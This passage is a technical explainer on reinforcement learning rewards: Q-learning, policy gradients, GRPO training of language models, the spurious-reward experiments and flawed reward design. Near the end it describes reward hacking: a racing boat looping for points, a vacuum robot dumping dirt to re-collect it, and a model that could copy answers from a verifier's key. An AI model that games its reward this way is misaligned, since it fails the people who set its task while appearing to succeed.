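If the transitions are also unknown, an agent has to collect data about them. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) study how much data an agent needs if it receives the reward function only after collecting the data. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in episodes of H steps and records states and actions but no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly an unfavourable one, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the recorded data alone.

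Acting at random does not work well in general, because a random walk can take exponentially long to reach distant states. Jin and colleagues therefore train the agent on artificial rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, they run an existing learning algorithm with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Together, the resulting policies reach every state that can be reached with reasonable probability. The agent then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records the transitions. Counting these transitions gives estimated transition probabilities, which value iteration can combine with any reward function supplied later.

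Some states are almost impossible to reach. In one of the paper's illustrations, the best policy reaches a certain state with probability one in a million. The agent can't learn much about that state, but it doesn't need to, because rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. If no policy can reach a state often, that state has almost no effect on any policy's value.

The number of episodes grows with S²A/ε², multiplied by a power of H, and Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the factor S². With a single reward function specified in advance, the number grows with SA/ε². Not knowing the reward during exploration therefore multiplies the number of episodes by another factor of S, which is a thousand for a thousand states. This is probably because a single task requires only the average of one table of next-state values, whereas preparing for every reward requires all the next-state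 probabilities. The same data can then be used for any number of reward functions, so a designer who adjusts the reward by trial and error does not need new data for each version.

Later work reduced the amount of data needed. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the separate goals and presents an algorithm that explores to reduce the estimation error for any policy under any reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a middle case in which only N reward functions matter. The extra factor is then on the order of log N, about 7 for a thousand reward functions, instead of S. The algorithm must still explore even if it knows all the candidate rewards from the start. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the data required in that case when only the transitions are unknown.

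Jin and colleagues note that their results also cover rewards that the agent observes while exploring, since enough visits to learn the transitions are also enough to estimate the rewards. If a person has to supply each reward, the number of requests also matters. The algorithm in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) first explores without rewards, then requests rewards for selected parts of the data. The number of requests does not grow as the required accuracy ε shrinks, whereas standard methods need on the order of 1/ε² requests.

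### Agents that receive the reward at test time

Tables of counts are impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a behavioral foundation model as an agent that trains on transitions without rewards in a fixed MDP and can then, at test time, output approximately optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent does no further learning or planning once it has the reward.

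One common design starts from the successor measure, which extends discounted visit counts to sets of states. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for a policy π, a first state s, a first action a and a set X as

M^π(s, a, X) = Σ γᵗ P(s_t is in X | s₀ = s, a₀ = a)

where the sum runs over all time steps t. Two networks approximate this measure as the product of two lists of numbers. One list, φ(s⁺), describes the state s⁺ that the agent may visit. The other depends on s, a and a task vector z. A third network learns a policy for each z, and training makes that policy optimal for the reward φ(s) · z. When the actual reward arrives, the program uses linear regression to find the z for which φ(s) · z fits it best, and runs the corresponding policy.

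*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the main evidence that this works, a 2023 experiment by Touati and colleagues. They tested agents on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks. On tasks not seen in training, one such method reached about 80% of the performance of leading methods trained fully on each task. The agents needed the reward for only a few states. In a simulator, however, a program can usually calculate the reward for any state, so these labels take almost no effort to produce.

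Outside a simulator, this step can be laborious. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard procedure requires either a formula for the reward or considerable labelling work. Their agent instead infers the task by acting. It tracks which reward functions are still plausible and chooses policies that would do well under an optimistic guess about the reward. On standard benchmarks, it identified and optimised an unseen reward function in a handful of episodes.

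*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) studies the same problem for rewards that come directly from a user, where nobody can produce a labelled dataset in advance. The agent explores using the ready-made policies, and must balance trying new ones against using the best one so far. Both approaches replace a known reward with an observed one. They would not help an agent that has no reward function and never observes a reward.

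Even with good labels, the regression can misrepresent the reward, because the list φ(s) has a fixed length and φ(s) · z can represent only some reward functions exactly. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) shows that least squares, the usual fitting method, minimises the error across all states but may reproduce high rewards inaccurately and so select a suboptimal policy. In an extreme version of the three-state example, the only feature has the same value for every move, so least squares assigns each move the average reward, −2, and both policies tie. The bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) depends on the largest error, which can stay large when the average error is small. The paper proposes an inference method that also accounts for which states the policy visits.

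### Planning with a reward that is never observed

An agent that has the reward function does not need to observe rewards while it acts. This is clearest in partially observable MDPs, where the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not identify it. The agent therefore keeps a belief b, which gives the probability of each possible state.

After an action a and an observation o, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. *QMDP-Net* (2017) gives the formula as

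b′(s′) = η O(s′, a, o) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of the observation in the new state and η makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The formula contains no reward. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise bases the agent's decisions on the history of actions and observations. An online shop, for example, can use the items in a customer's cart but not the parts of the customer's state that it cannot see.

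The reward enters when the agent compares actions. Since it knows r(s,a), it can average the reward over the states it considers possible, and the Bellman optimality equation becomes

V*(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) r(s,a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V*(b′) ]

where the second sum runs over observations. *MAGIC* (2020), a method for planning under hidden states, defines the value of a policy in the same way, as the expected discounted sum of rewards in the true states, which the agent never sees directly.

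Suppose an agent in B knows the reward table but not whether A is to the left or the right. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. A sensor that is correct 80% of the time indicates that A is on the left, so the agent raises its probability for "left" to 0.8. A round trip to the left is now worth 0.8 × (−8.2) + 0.2 × (−0.1) = −6.58 on average, and one to the right is worth −1.72, so the agent goes right. It has used the −10 in this calculation without receiving it. If the agent did receive rewards, they would help reveal the state, since a −10 would show that it had moved to A. The designer would then have to include them among the observations.

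Hidden states make the computation much harder. Chen and Wang cite a 1987 result that planning with partial information is PSPACE-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories, and it exists even when the entire reward table is available.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe a problem as hopeless for a learner if its rewards are never observable. If the reward function and transitions are known, the same problem can be solved by ordinary dynamic programming. *Beyond Optimism* gives an example with a small coin, a large coin and a button that makes the coins' rewards observable at a cost. A learner has to press the button to find out which coin is worth more, although pressing it is not part of the optimal policy. A planner that has the reward table can go straight to the large coin and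 collect its reward without observing it.

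## Model-free learning and the reward in each update

Dynamic programming starts from complete tables of rewards and transition probabilities. A model-free method has neither table and learns instead from transitions, each of which provides a state, an action, a next state and a reward. The best-known such method is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*.

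### From the equation to Q-learning

Q-learning starts from the optimality equation for action values:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′)

A learner without a model can't compute either term on the right, but it can take action a in state s and see what happens. The environment then returns a reward r, which equals r(s,a) on average, and a next state s′, which occurs with exactly the probability P(s′ | s, a). The learner puts r in place of r(s,a) and replaces the sum over all next states with the one that occurred. It also uses its current table Q, since it doesn't have Q*. The result is the target of the update:

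r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

A single target is a noisy draw, and overwriting the old entry with it would discard everything learned from earlier draws. Q-learning therefore moves the entry only part of the way:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves one entry toward its target. All other entries stay the same. Wu calls the method model-free because it requires only samples from the transition and reward functions, not the functions themselves.

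In the three-state example, let all values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The learner moves from B to A and observes −10. The target is −10 + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and the entry moves halfway there, to −5. Three more moves complete a tour of the arrows:

| Move | Reward | Target | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | −10 | −10 + 0.9 × 0 = −10 | −5 |
| A to B | +2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 1 |
| B to C | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 | −0.5 |
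| C to B | +1 | 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.55 | 0.275 |

In the second row, the best value at B is still 0, because the learner has not yet tried the move to C. After four moves, the greedy choice at B is already correct, since −0.5 is greater than −5. With more visits, the two entries approach their true values, −0.526 and −8.626.

Now suppose the reward for the first move never arrives. The learner still observes the move from B to A, and its table has a 0 for A, but the target is an unknown reward plus 0. A reward of −10 would give a new value of −5, and a reward of +50 would give +25. The state, action and next state are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to tell which update is right. Entering 0 for the reward would be a guess, and skipping the update would mean learning nothing from the move. Methods for hidden rewards therefore need another source for the missing number.

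### The conditions for convergence

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

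The rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the last condition. Their sum is infinite, which lets the learner correct any starting error, and the sum of their squares is finite, which makes the noise shrink to zero. A constant rate of 0.5 violates the condition, but the learner still converges in the example because the rewards are certain. If the move from B to A instead gave a reward of 0 or −20 with equal probability, each update at a rate of 0.5 would move the entry halfway toward the latest draw, so the entry would never settle.

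Watkins and Dayan's notion of experience already includes a reward at every update, so the list does not state it as a separate condition. In each step, the agent observes its state, selects an action, observes the next state, receives a payoff and adjusts its table. Together with the third condition, this means that the guarantee assumes infinitely many reward samples for every action in every state. They concede that this is a strong condition, but add that when rewards and transitions are random, no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker one.

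Their proof uses the rewards directly. It represents each step as a card listing the state, action, next state, reward and learning rate, with the cards stacked newest on top. The stack defines an artificial decision process. To take action a in state s, a player removes cards from the top until one matches s and a, then flips a coin whose probability of heads is the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching for a match. A player who reaches the bottom collects the initial table entry and stops.

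The optimal action values of this card game are exactly the entries of the Q-learning table. As the stack grows, the game's average rewards and transition frequencies approach those of the real process, so its optimal values approach Q*. The player collects the reward written on each card, so the game's values would be undefined if a card's reward were missing.

The steps that Q-learning learns from do not have to come from one continuous run, so it can use a log that someone else recorded, provided that the log contains the rewards and covers every action in every state. Its convergence guarantee does not extend to neural networks, because they don't store a separate value for each state-action pair.

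Unlike a method that reads rewards from a table, a learner that observes them must keep making bad moves, such as the one from B to A, to meet the third condition. For this reason, Cafiero (2026), in *Q-learning*, recommends value iteration when mistakes during learning have serious consequences and a complete model is available.

### SARSA, Monte Carlo estimation and policy gradients

Other model-free methods also learn without the transition probabilities or the reward function, but they differ in how they use the observed rewards and in what they estimate.

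| Method | Quantity used in the update | Dropped | Kept | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′,a′) | Transition probabilities, reward function | One reward | The optimality equation |
| SARSA | r + γ Q(s′,a′) | The same, and the maximum | One reward | The linear equation for the current policy |
| Monte Carlo | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | The same, and the estimate for the next state | Every reward to the end | The value of the current policy |
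| Policy gradient | Return × gradient of the log-probability of the action | The same, and often the value table | Every reward to the end | The highest expected return |

SARSA takes its name from the five items in its update, which are the state, action, reward, next state and next action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here a′ is the action that the learner takes next, even if it is a poor one. Singh and colleagues call such methods on-policy and count Q-learning as off-policy, because it updates its values from hypothetical actions. Suppose a learner in the three-state example chooses between A and C at random with equal probability. From its experience, Q-learning would converge to −0.526 for the move from B to C, while SARSA would converge to −17.79, because half of the later visits to B lead to A. SARSA can still reach Q* only if the policy becomes greedy over time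 while continuing to try every action.

Monte Carlo estimation waits until the end of an episode, adds up the discounted rewards and moves the entry toward the total:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … − Q(s,a) ]

If an episode consists of the moves B, A, B, C, B, the return is −10 + 1.8 − 0.81 + 0.729 = −8.281. This method needs no value for the next state, but a single missing reward leaves the return unknown. In Q-learning, a missing reward would directly affect only one update.

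Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy to raise its expected return, which is the sum over all possible histories of each history's probability times its return. The probability of a history is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in the sum depend on θ, so the transition probabilities drop out of the gradient. For one decision, the update is

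θ ← θ + η G ∇ log π(a | s)

where η is the step size, G the return that followed and ∇ the gradient with respect to θ. The reward function drops out as well, and its only trace is the number G.

Suppose the policy at B goes to A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 at the starting value θ = 0. The agent goes to A and back, for a return of −8.2. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5, so with η = 0.1 the update gives θ = −0.41, and the probability of going to A falls to 0.40. A round trip through C has a return of −0.1. Because this is also negative, the rule would slightly lower the probability of C after a visit there. Practitioners avoid this by subtracting from the return a baseline that doesn't depend on the action. With the average of the two returns, −4.15, as the baseline, the trip through A counts as −4.05 and the one through C as +4.05. The baseline leaves the average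 direction of the update unchanged.

This update does not use the Bellman optimality equation. Gradient ascent can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a better policy exists.

### Learning a model and its reward part

An agent without a model can also estimate one and plan with it. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each next state followed each state and action, and the reward r̂(s,a) by averaging the rewards it observed after taking a in s. It can also train a neural network to estimate the reward by minimising the squared error (r̂(s,a) − r)² over the recorded transitions, where r is the observed reward.

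The estimate becomes more accurate with more observations. By the earlier bound, keeping the loss below 1 requires an estimate accurate to within 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. If the observed rewards have a standard deviation of 1, reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 400 observations of each action in each state, and reaching 0.005 takes 40,000.

Watkins and Dayan discuss methods of this kind from the 1980s, which plan as if the current estimates were accurate. This approach is called certainty equivalence, and they note that it "costs dearly in the early stages of learning". They also describe a continuum between Q-learning and certainty equivalence. A Q-learner that stores its transitions can reuse each one several times. In the limit of infinitely many repetitions, it computes the optimal actions for the world that its sample describes, as certainty equivalence does.

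A learned reward model reduces the number of rewards that the agent has to observe. It predicts rewards for simulated transitions, and a neural network also outputs predictions for actions that the agent has never tried, though these may be badly wrong. After the moves B, A, B, for example, an agent has seen rewards of −10 and +2, which give it no information about the reward for moving to C. Transitions recorded without rewards can improve the agent's estimate of the dynamics, but they contain no data for fitting the reward model.

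### Training language models on checked answers

Developers now train language models for mathematics and programming with a form of policy gradient. The state is the prompt and the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. A program called a verifier checks the finished response by comparing its final answer with an answer key or by running its code against tests. The verifier returns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

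Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name of this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to the Tülu 3 training recipe, and say DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. They write that most open reasoning models now rely on it. The verifier replaces the reward model that earlier methods trained on human comparisons.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model generates a group of answers, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer i:

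Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, so the update does not single out the step where a solution went wrong. If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect.

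If all four scores are equal, every reward matches the mean, so all the advantages are 0 and the group contributes nothing to the gradient, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. Equal scores are common on hard questions. If a model answers correctly 5% of the time, the probability that four answers all get the same score is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴, or about 81%. With sixteen answers, it is still 44%. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called DAPO that filters out such groups.

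GRPO also limits the size of each update. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives the standard objective, in which the advantage multiplies ρ, the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. The algorithm clips this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a rewarded answer beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase the objective further. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference version. *Prioritizing the Best* proposes a new training method that changes only how the rewards are constructed.

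GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it does not try to solve the Bellman optimality equation. It uses the mean score of a group of answers as the baseline and needs no value table. It still needs a score for each answer it generates, and the scores within a group have to differ.

### Reading the reward code

Most reinforcement learning methods treat the reward function as a black box, although in most applications a user had to program it. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) argue that the learner therefore does not have to discover rewards one at a time. They propose showing the learner the reward function's code in a form whose structure it can use.

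A reward machine is a finite set of internal states with rules for moving between them. According to the definition in *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), a labelling function identifies which events occurred in a transition, such as picking up a parcel. Those events and the machine's current internal state determine its next one. Each internal state has its own reward function, so the agent can earn different rewards for the same move at different times. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail to an office, using a machine with two internal states. The agent earns nothing in the first state. Collecting the mail moves the machine to the second, where delivery earns a reward.

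A reward machine can also express the task of the guard at B who should visit A and C alternately. No reward function on the three states alone could make that behavior strictly best. The machine has two internal states, "A is next" and "C is next". In the first, arriving at A gives a reward of 1 and switches the machine to the second. In the second, arriving at C gives a reward of 1 and switches it back. All other moves give a reward of 0. A learner that tracks both the room and the internal state faces an ordinary MDP with six states.

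A learner with access to the machine can also reuse its experience. When it moves from B to A while A is next, it receives a reward of 1. It can work out from the machine that the same move would have brought a reward of 0 if C had been next, so it can make two updates from one move. Toro Icarte and Klassen report that exploiting the structure in such ways reduced the amount of experience needed and improved the final policies, in both small tabular problems and continuous ones.

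The objection is right that a learner often doesn't need to observe rewards one at a time. But a learner that reads the code has a known reward instead of an observed one, and the same numbers enter its updates. The code also has to contain the reward, as a chess program's scoring rule does. A dust sensor's software contains an instruction to return the measured weight, and a robot that reads it still doesn't know how much dust lies in the next room. For a language model, the verifier's code could include the answer key. A model that could read the key could copy the answers, but copying would be useless for questions that have no key.

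### Gains from random rewards

Experiments in 2025 seemed to call for a more basic revision, because some language models improved when the reward contained no information about the task. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with the same training settings but different rules for assigning a reward of 1 or 0. When the rule rewarded wrong answers, training was also restricted to questions for which a wrong label was available. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

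| An answer scores 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| It matches a label chosen because it is wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

The coin flip is the hardest of these to explain because it gives every answer the same expected reward, 0.5. All policies therefore have the same value under the Bellman equation, and a Q-learning table would converge to equal values for every answer.

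GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so if most randomly rewarded answers are correct, most penalised answers are correct too. Shao and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that random rewards help because most rewarded answers happen to be correct. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a 2025 post by co-author Nathan Lambert, adds that the random reward was the only one in the study whose advantages were independent of what the model wrote.

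The proposed explanation is that clipping favours what the model already tends to do. Because ρ is a ratio, the largest increase that clipping allows is proportional to the old probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 before reaching the limit, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random updates would then strengthen existing behaviours, some of which may be useful. In 65% of its answers, this model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. About 61% of those answers were correct, compared with roughly a third of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

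Other results in the paper support the part about habits. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked an effective habit of this kind, mostly stayed flat or got worse under random rewards. The evidence on clipping is weaker. Without clipping, random rewards brought no robust improvement over 650 steps, but results varied widely and some runs improved. In the abstract of the paper's 2026 version, Shao and colleagues nevertheless present clipping bias as the explanation.

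A rival explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports signs that the Qwen2.5 models' training data included widely used benchmarks, among them MATH-500. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked, accurate rewards produced steady improvement beyond the original model's limits, while random or incorrect rewards did not. Shao and colleagues had found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended. Accurate rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

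Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If an unsuitable prompt lowers a model's initial score, training can raise the score by undoing that effect. *Spurious Rewards* also reports that the model was very sensitive to prompts, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its initial accuracy.

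Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and also saw gains, but their results on clipping were the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimate that it contributed at least 17 times less to the update than the unclipped part did. They also found gains in a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 as the updates grew too large. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve similarly, although it may have had the same exposure to the test. They conclude that leaked test problems cannot account for the whole effect.

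An alternative proposed explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of G answers are correct, a perfect verifier gives the correct answers a total reward, relative to the group mean, of n(1 − n/G). Coin flips reduce this total by n(G − n)/G on average, which is 3 for 12 correct answers out of 16 and 4 for 8. The random fluctuations are also smaller with 12 correct answers. But the expected loss equals the original total, so the average push toward correct answers is zero for a model of any strength. The calculation can explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

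In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the model that receives the updates. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly after, when training had moved to more selective data. Both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each, and were then tested on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier version improved by 2.9 points on average and the later one by 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what each model had already learned.

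The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The rewards were equally random in both cases, so the useful information came from the instruction and the model's earlier training.

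These gains are also less dependable than the best runs suggest. When the later version of OLMo-2 learned from the earlier version's answers, its score rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained an average of about 0.4 points. Identifying the best run requires a test with correct answers, and the random reward left out that information.

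## Why rewards are often missing or wrong in practice

The usual sources of rewards that carry information about a task differ in the resources they require and the tasks they cover.

| Source | Main cost | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | Almost nothing | Outside games, or when points and winning come apart |
| Sensor | Installation and calibration | Anything it can't measure, and conditions its designer did not expect |
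| Hand-written formula | Expert time and repeated training runs | Goals that need exact rates of exchange |
| Test program | Writing the tests | Answers that the tests misjudge or can't check |
| Human judge | A person's time for every number | Large numbers of transitions, and quantities that are hard to see |

### Game rules and sensors

The rules of a game are enough to define the reward if winning is the whole goal, as in chess, but many video games also award points along the way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a racing game in which a boat loops in place to collect points instead of winning the race. The game awarded the points correctly under its rules, but they did not measure what the designers wanted.

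Sensors can supply rewards for physical tasks at almost no cost per reading, but those rewards can be wrong in conditions the designer didn't plan for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer who trains a perception system to recognise grass and dirt, then writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the engineer hadn't planned for. The perception system outputs a meaningless terrain type, so the reward for crossing the lava is arbitrary and the robot may drive into it. The learner still receives a number and has no sign that anything is wrong, whereas an unobserved reward, ⊥, would leave a visible gap in the record.

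### Driving and exact rates of exchange

When a task has no rulebook or suitable sensor, a designer can write a formula for the reward, but it can be hard to specify how to trade off the different aims. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example and proposes inferring the reward from an expert's driving instead.

A passenger wants a quick, comfortable trip, but the reward formula has to specify how much speed counts against comfort. Suppose it subtracts 1 for each minute of travel and w for each hard braking. A driving style that saves three minutes but adds four hard brakings scores higher if w is below 0.75 and lower if w is above it. The designer has to choose a value for w, even if no passenger has ever thought about this trade-off.

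Time and comfort are only two of the aims of driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) also lists collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. If the designer leaves out comfort, the optimal policy may accelerate and brake harshly. If the reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, it counts some of the same damage twice. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, so the weights on these aims may also have to change from place to place.

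The penalty for a crash shows how much a single rate can matter. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 per kilometre and loses c in a crash, a parked car earns 0, and there is no discounting. A car that crashes once every K kilometres averages 1 − c/K per kilometre, so driving scores higher than parking whenever K is greater than c. With c = 100, a car that crashes every 150 km still scores higher by driving than by parking. A designer who wants at least 500,000 km between crashes has to set c to 500,000.

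Knox and colleagues made this comparison for published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 closely. For nine of these, they could estimate the total reward of a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip that crashed a higher total than staying parked. In the simple formula above, this happens when c is less than half the length of the trip.

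Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same under each of the nine reward functions. Even under the strictest one, that rate was 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they say should not have to meet real-world standards.

Designers have a practical reason to set penalties low. A car that still drives badly may learn from a high penalty never to move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward still describes the task.

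Designers also add rewards for behaviour they expect to help. Knox and colleagues found such additions in 13 of the 19 papers, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. The penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

### How practitioners write reward functions

All eight author teams who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had chosen weights, trained a policy, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the formula until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had also used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

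Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning as they designed a reward for an agent in a small grid. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. At each step the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses this goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties meant to guide the agent.

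The researchers used value iteration to check whether each submitted reward led to the right policy. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards did, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the participants had therefore written a reward that fails in some layouts.

One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though their ranking of the four states seems reasonable. Each step there without thirst earns 0.3, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

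Booth and colleagues attribute such mistakes mainly to judging each state in isolation, which 83% of participants did. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Many participants seem to have written something closer to the value V(s) than to the reward r(s,a). The algorithm then added up these judgments as if each were the reward for a single step.

People who design a reward by trial and error also fit it to the algorithm they test it with. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms, but didn't submit it.

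In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents met the true goal. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These results come from one small grid, and the human sessions lasted an hour, so the percentages may differ in professional projects. The grid was also much simpler than driving, and its goal had an exact formula.

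Without such a formula, researchers need another standard to judge a reward by. For *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for simplified driving tasks. The true reward was unknown, so the researchers counted violations, such as colliding or leaving the track, of seven criteria that someone also had to write. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric to help practitioners choose a reward that fits another person's preferences, and describes a study of its use with 11 practitioners on a version of the same food-and-water grid.

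Language models can now do much of the work of writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 published methods into a common framework and compares six of them. In a typical method, a language model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains a policy with each, and the model revises the best one. In one round for a simulated robot that had to press a button, the model wrote eight functions that all passed the initial code check, but the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. These methods save the expert's time, but they still need a score to identify the best policy. Some take the score from the benchmark, and others use a vision model to rate images of the result.

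### Rewards that are present but wrong

The classic example of a faulty reward is a vacuum robot that earns a reward for each piece of dirt it collects. The optimal policy for this reward is to dump the dirt and collect it again, over and over. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits the example to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence.

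Suppose a room contains five pieces of dirt, a cleaning robot collects one per step for a reward of 1, and emptying its bin onto the floor takes one step. With γ = 0.9, a robot that cleans the room and stops has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 4.10. A robot that then empties its bin and starts again earns the same rewards every six steps, for a return of 4.10/(1 − 0.9⁶) = 8.74. The Bellman equation correctly assigns dumping a higher value than stopping, and a better algorithm would only find the dumping policy sooner.

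A penalty of 1 for each piece dumped would fix this fault. Dumping five pieces and collecting them again would then be worth −5 + 0.9 × 4.10 = −1.31. But the designer has to anticipate the dumping, and the robot needs a way to measure it.

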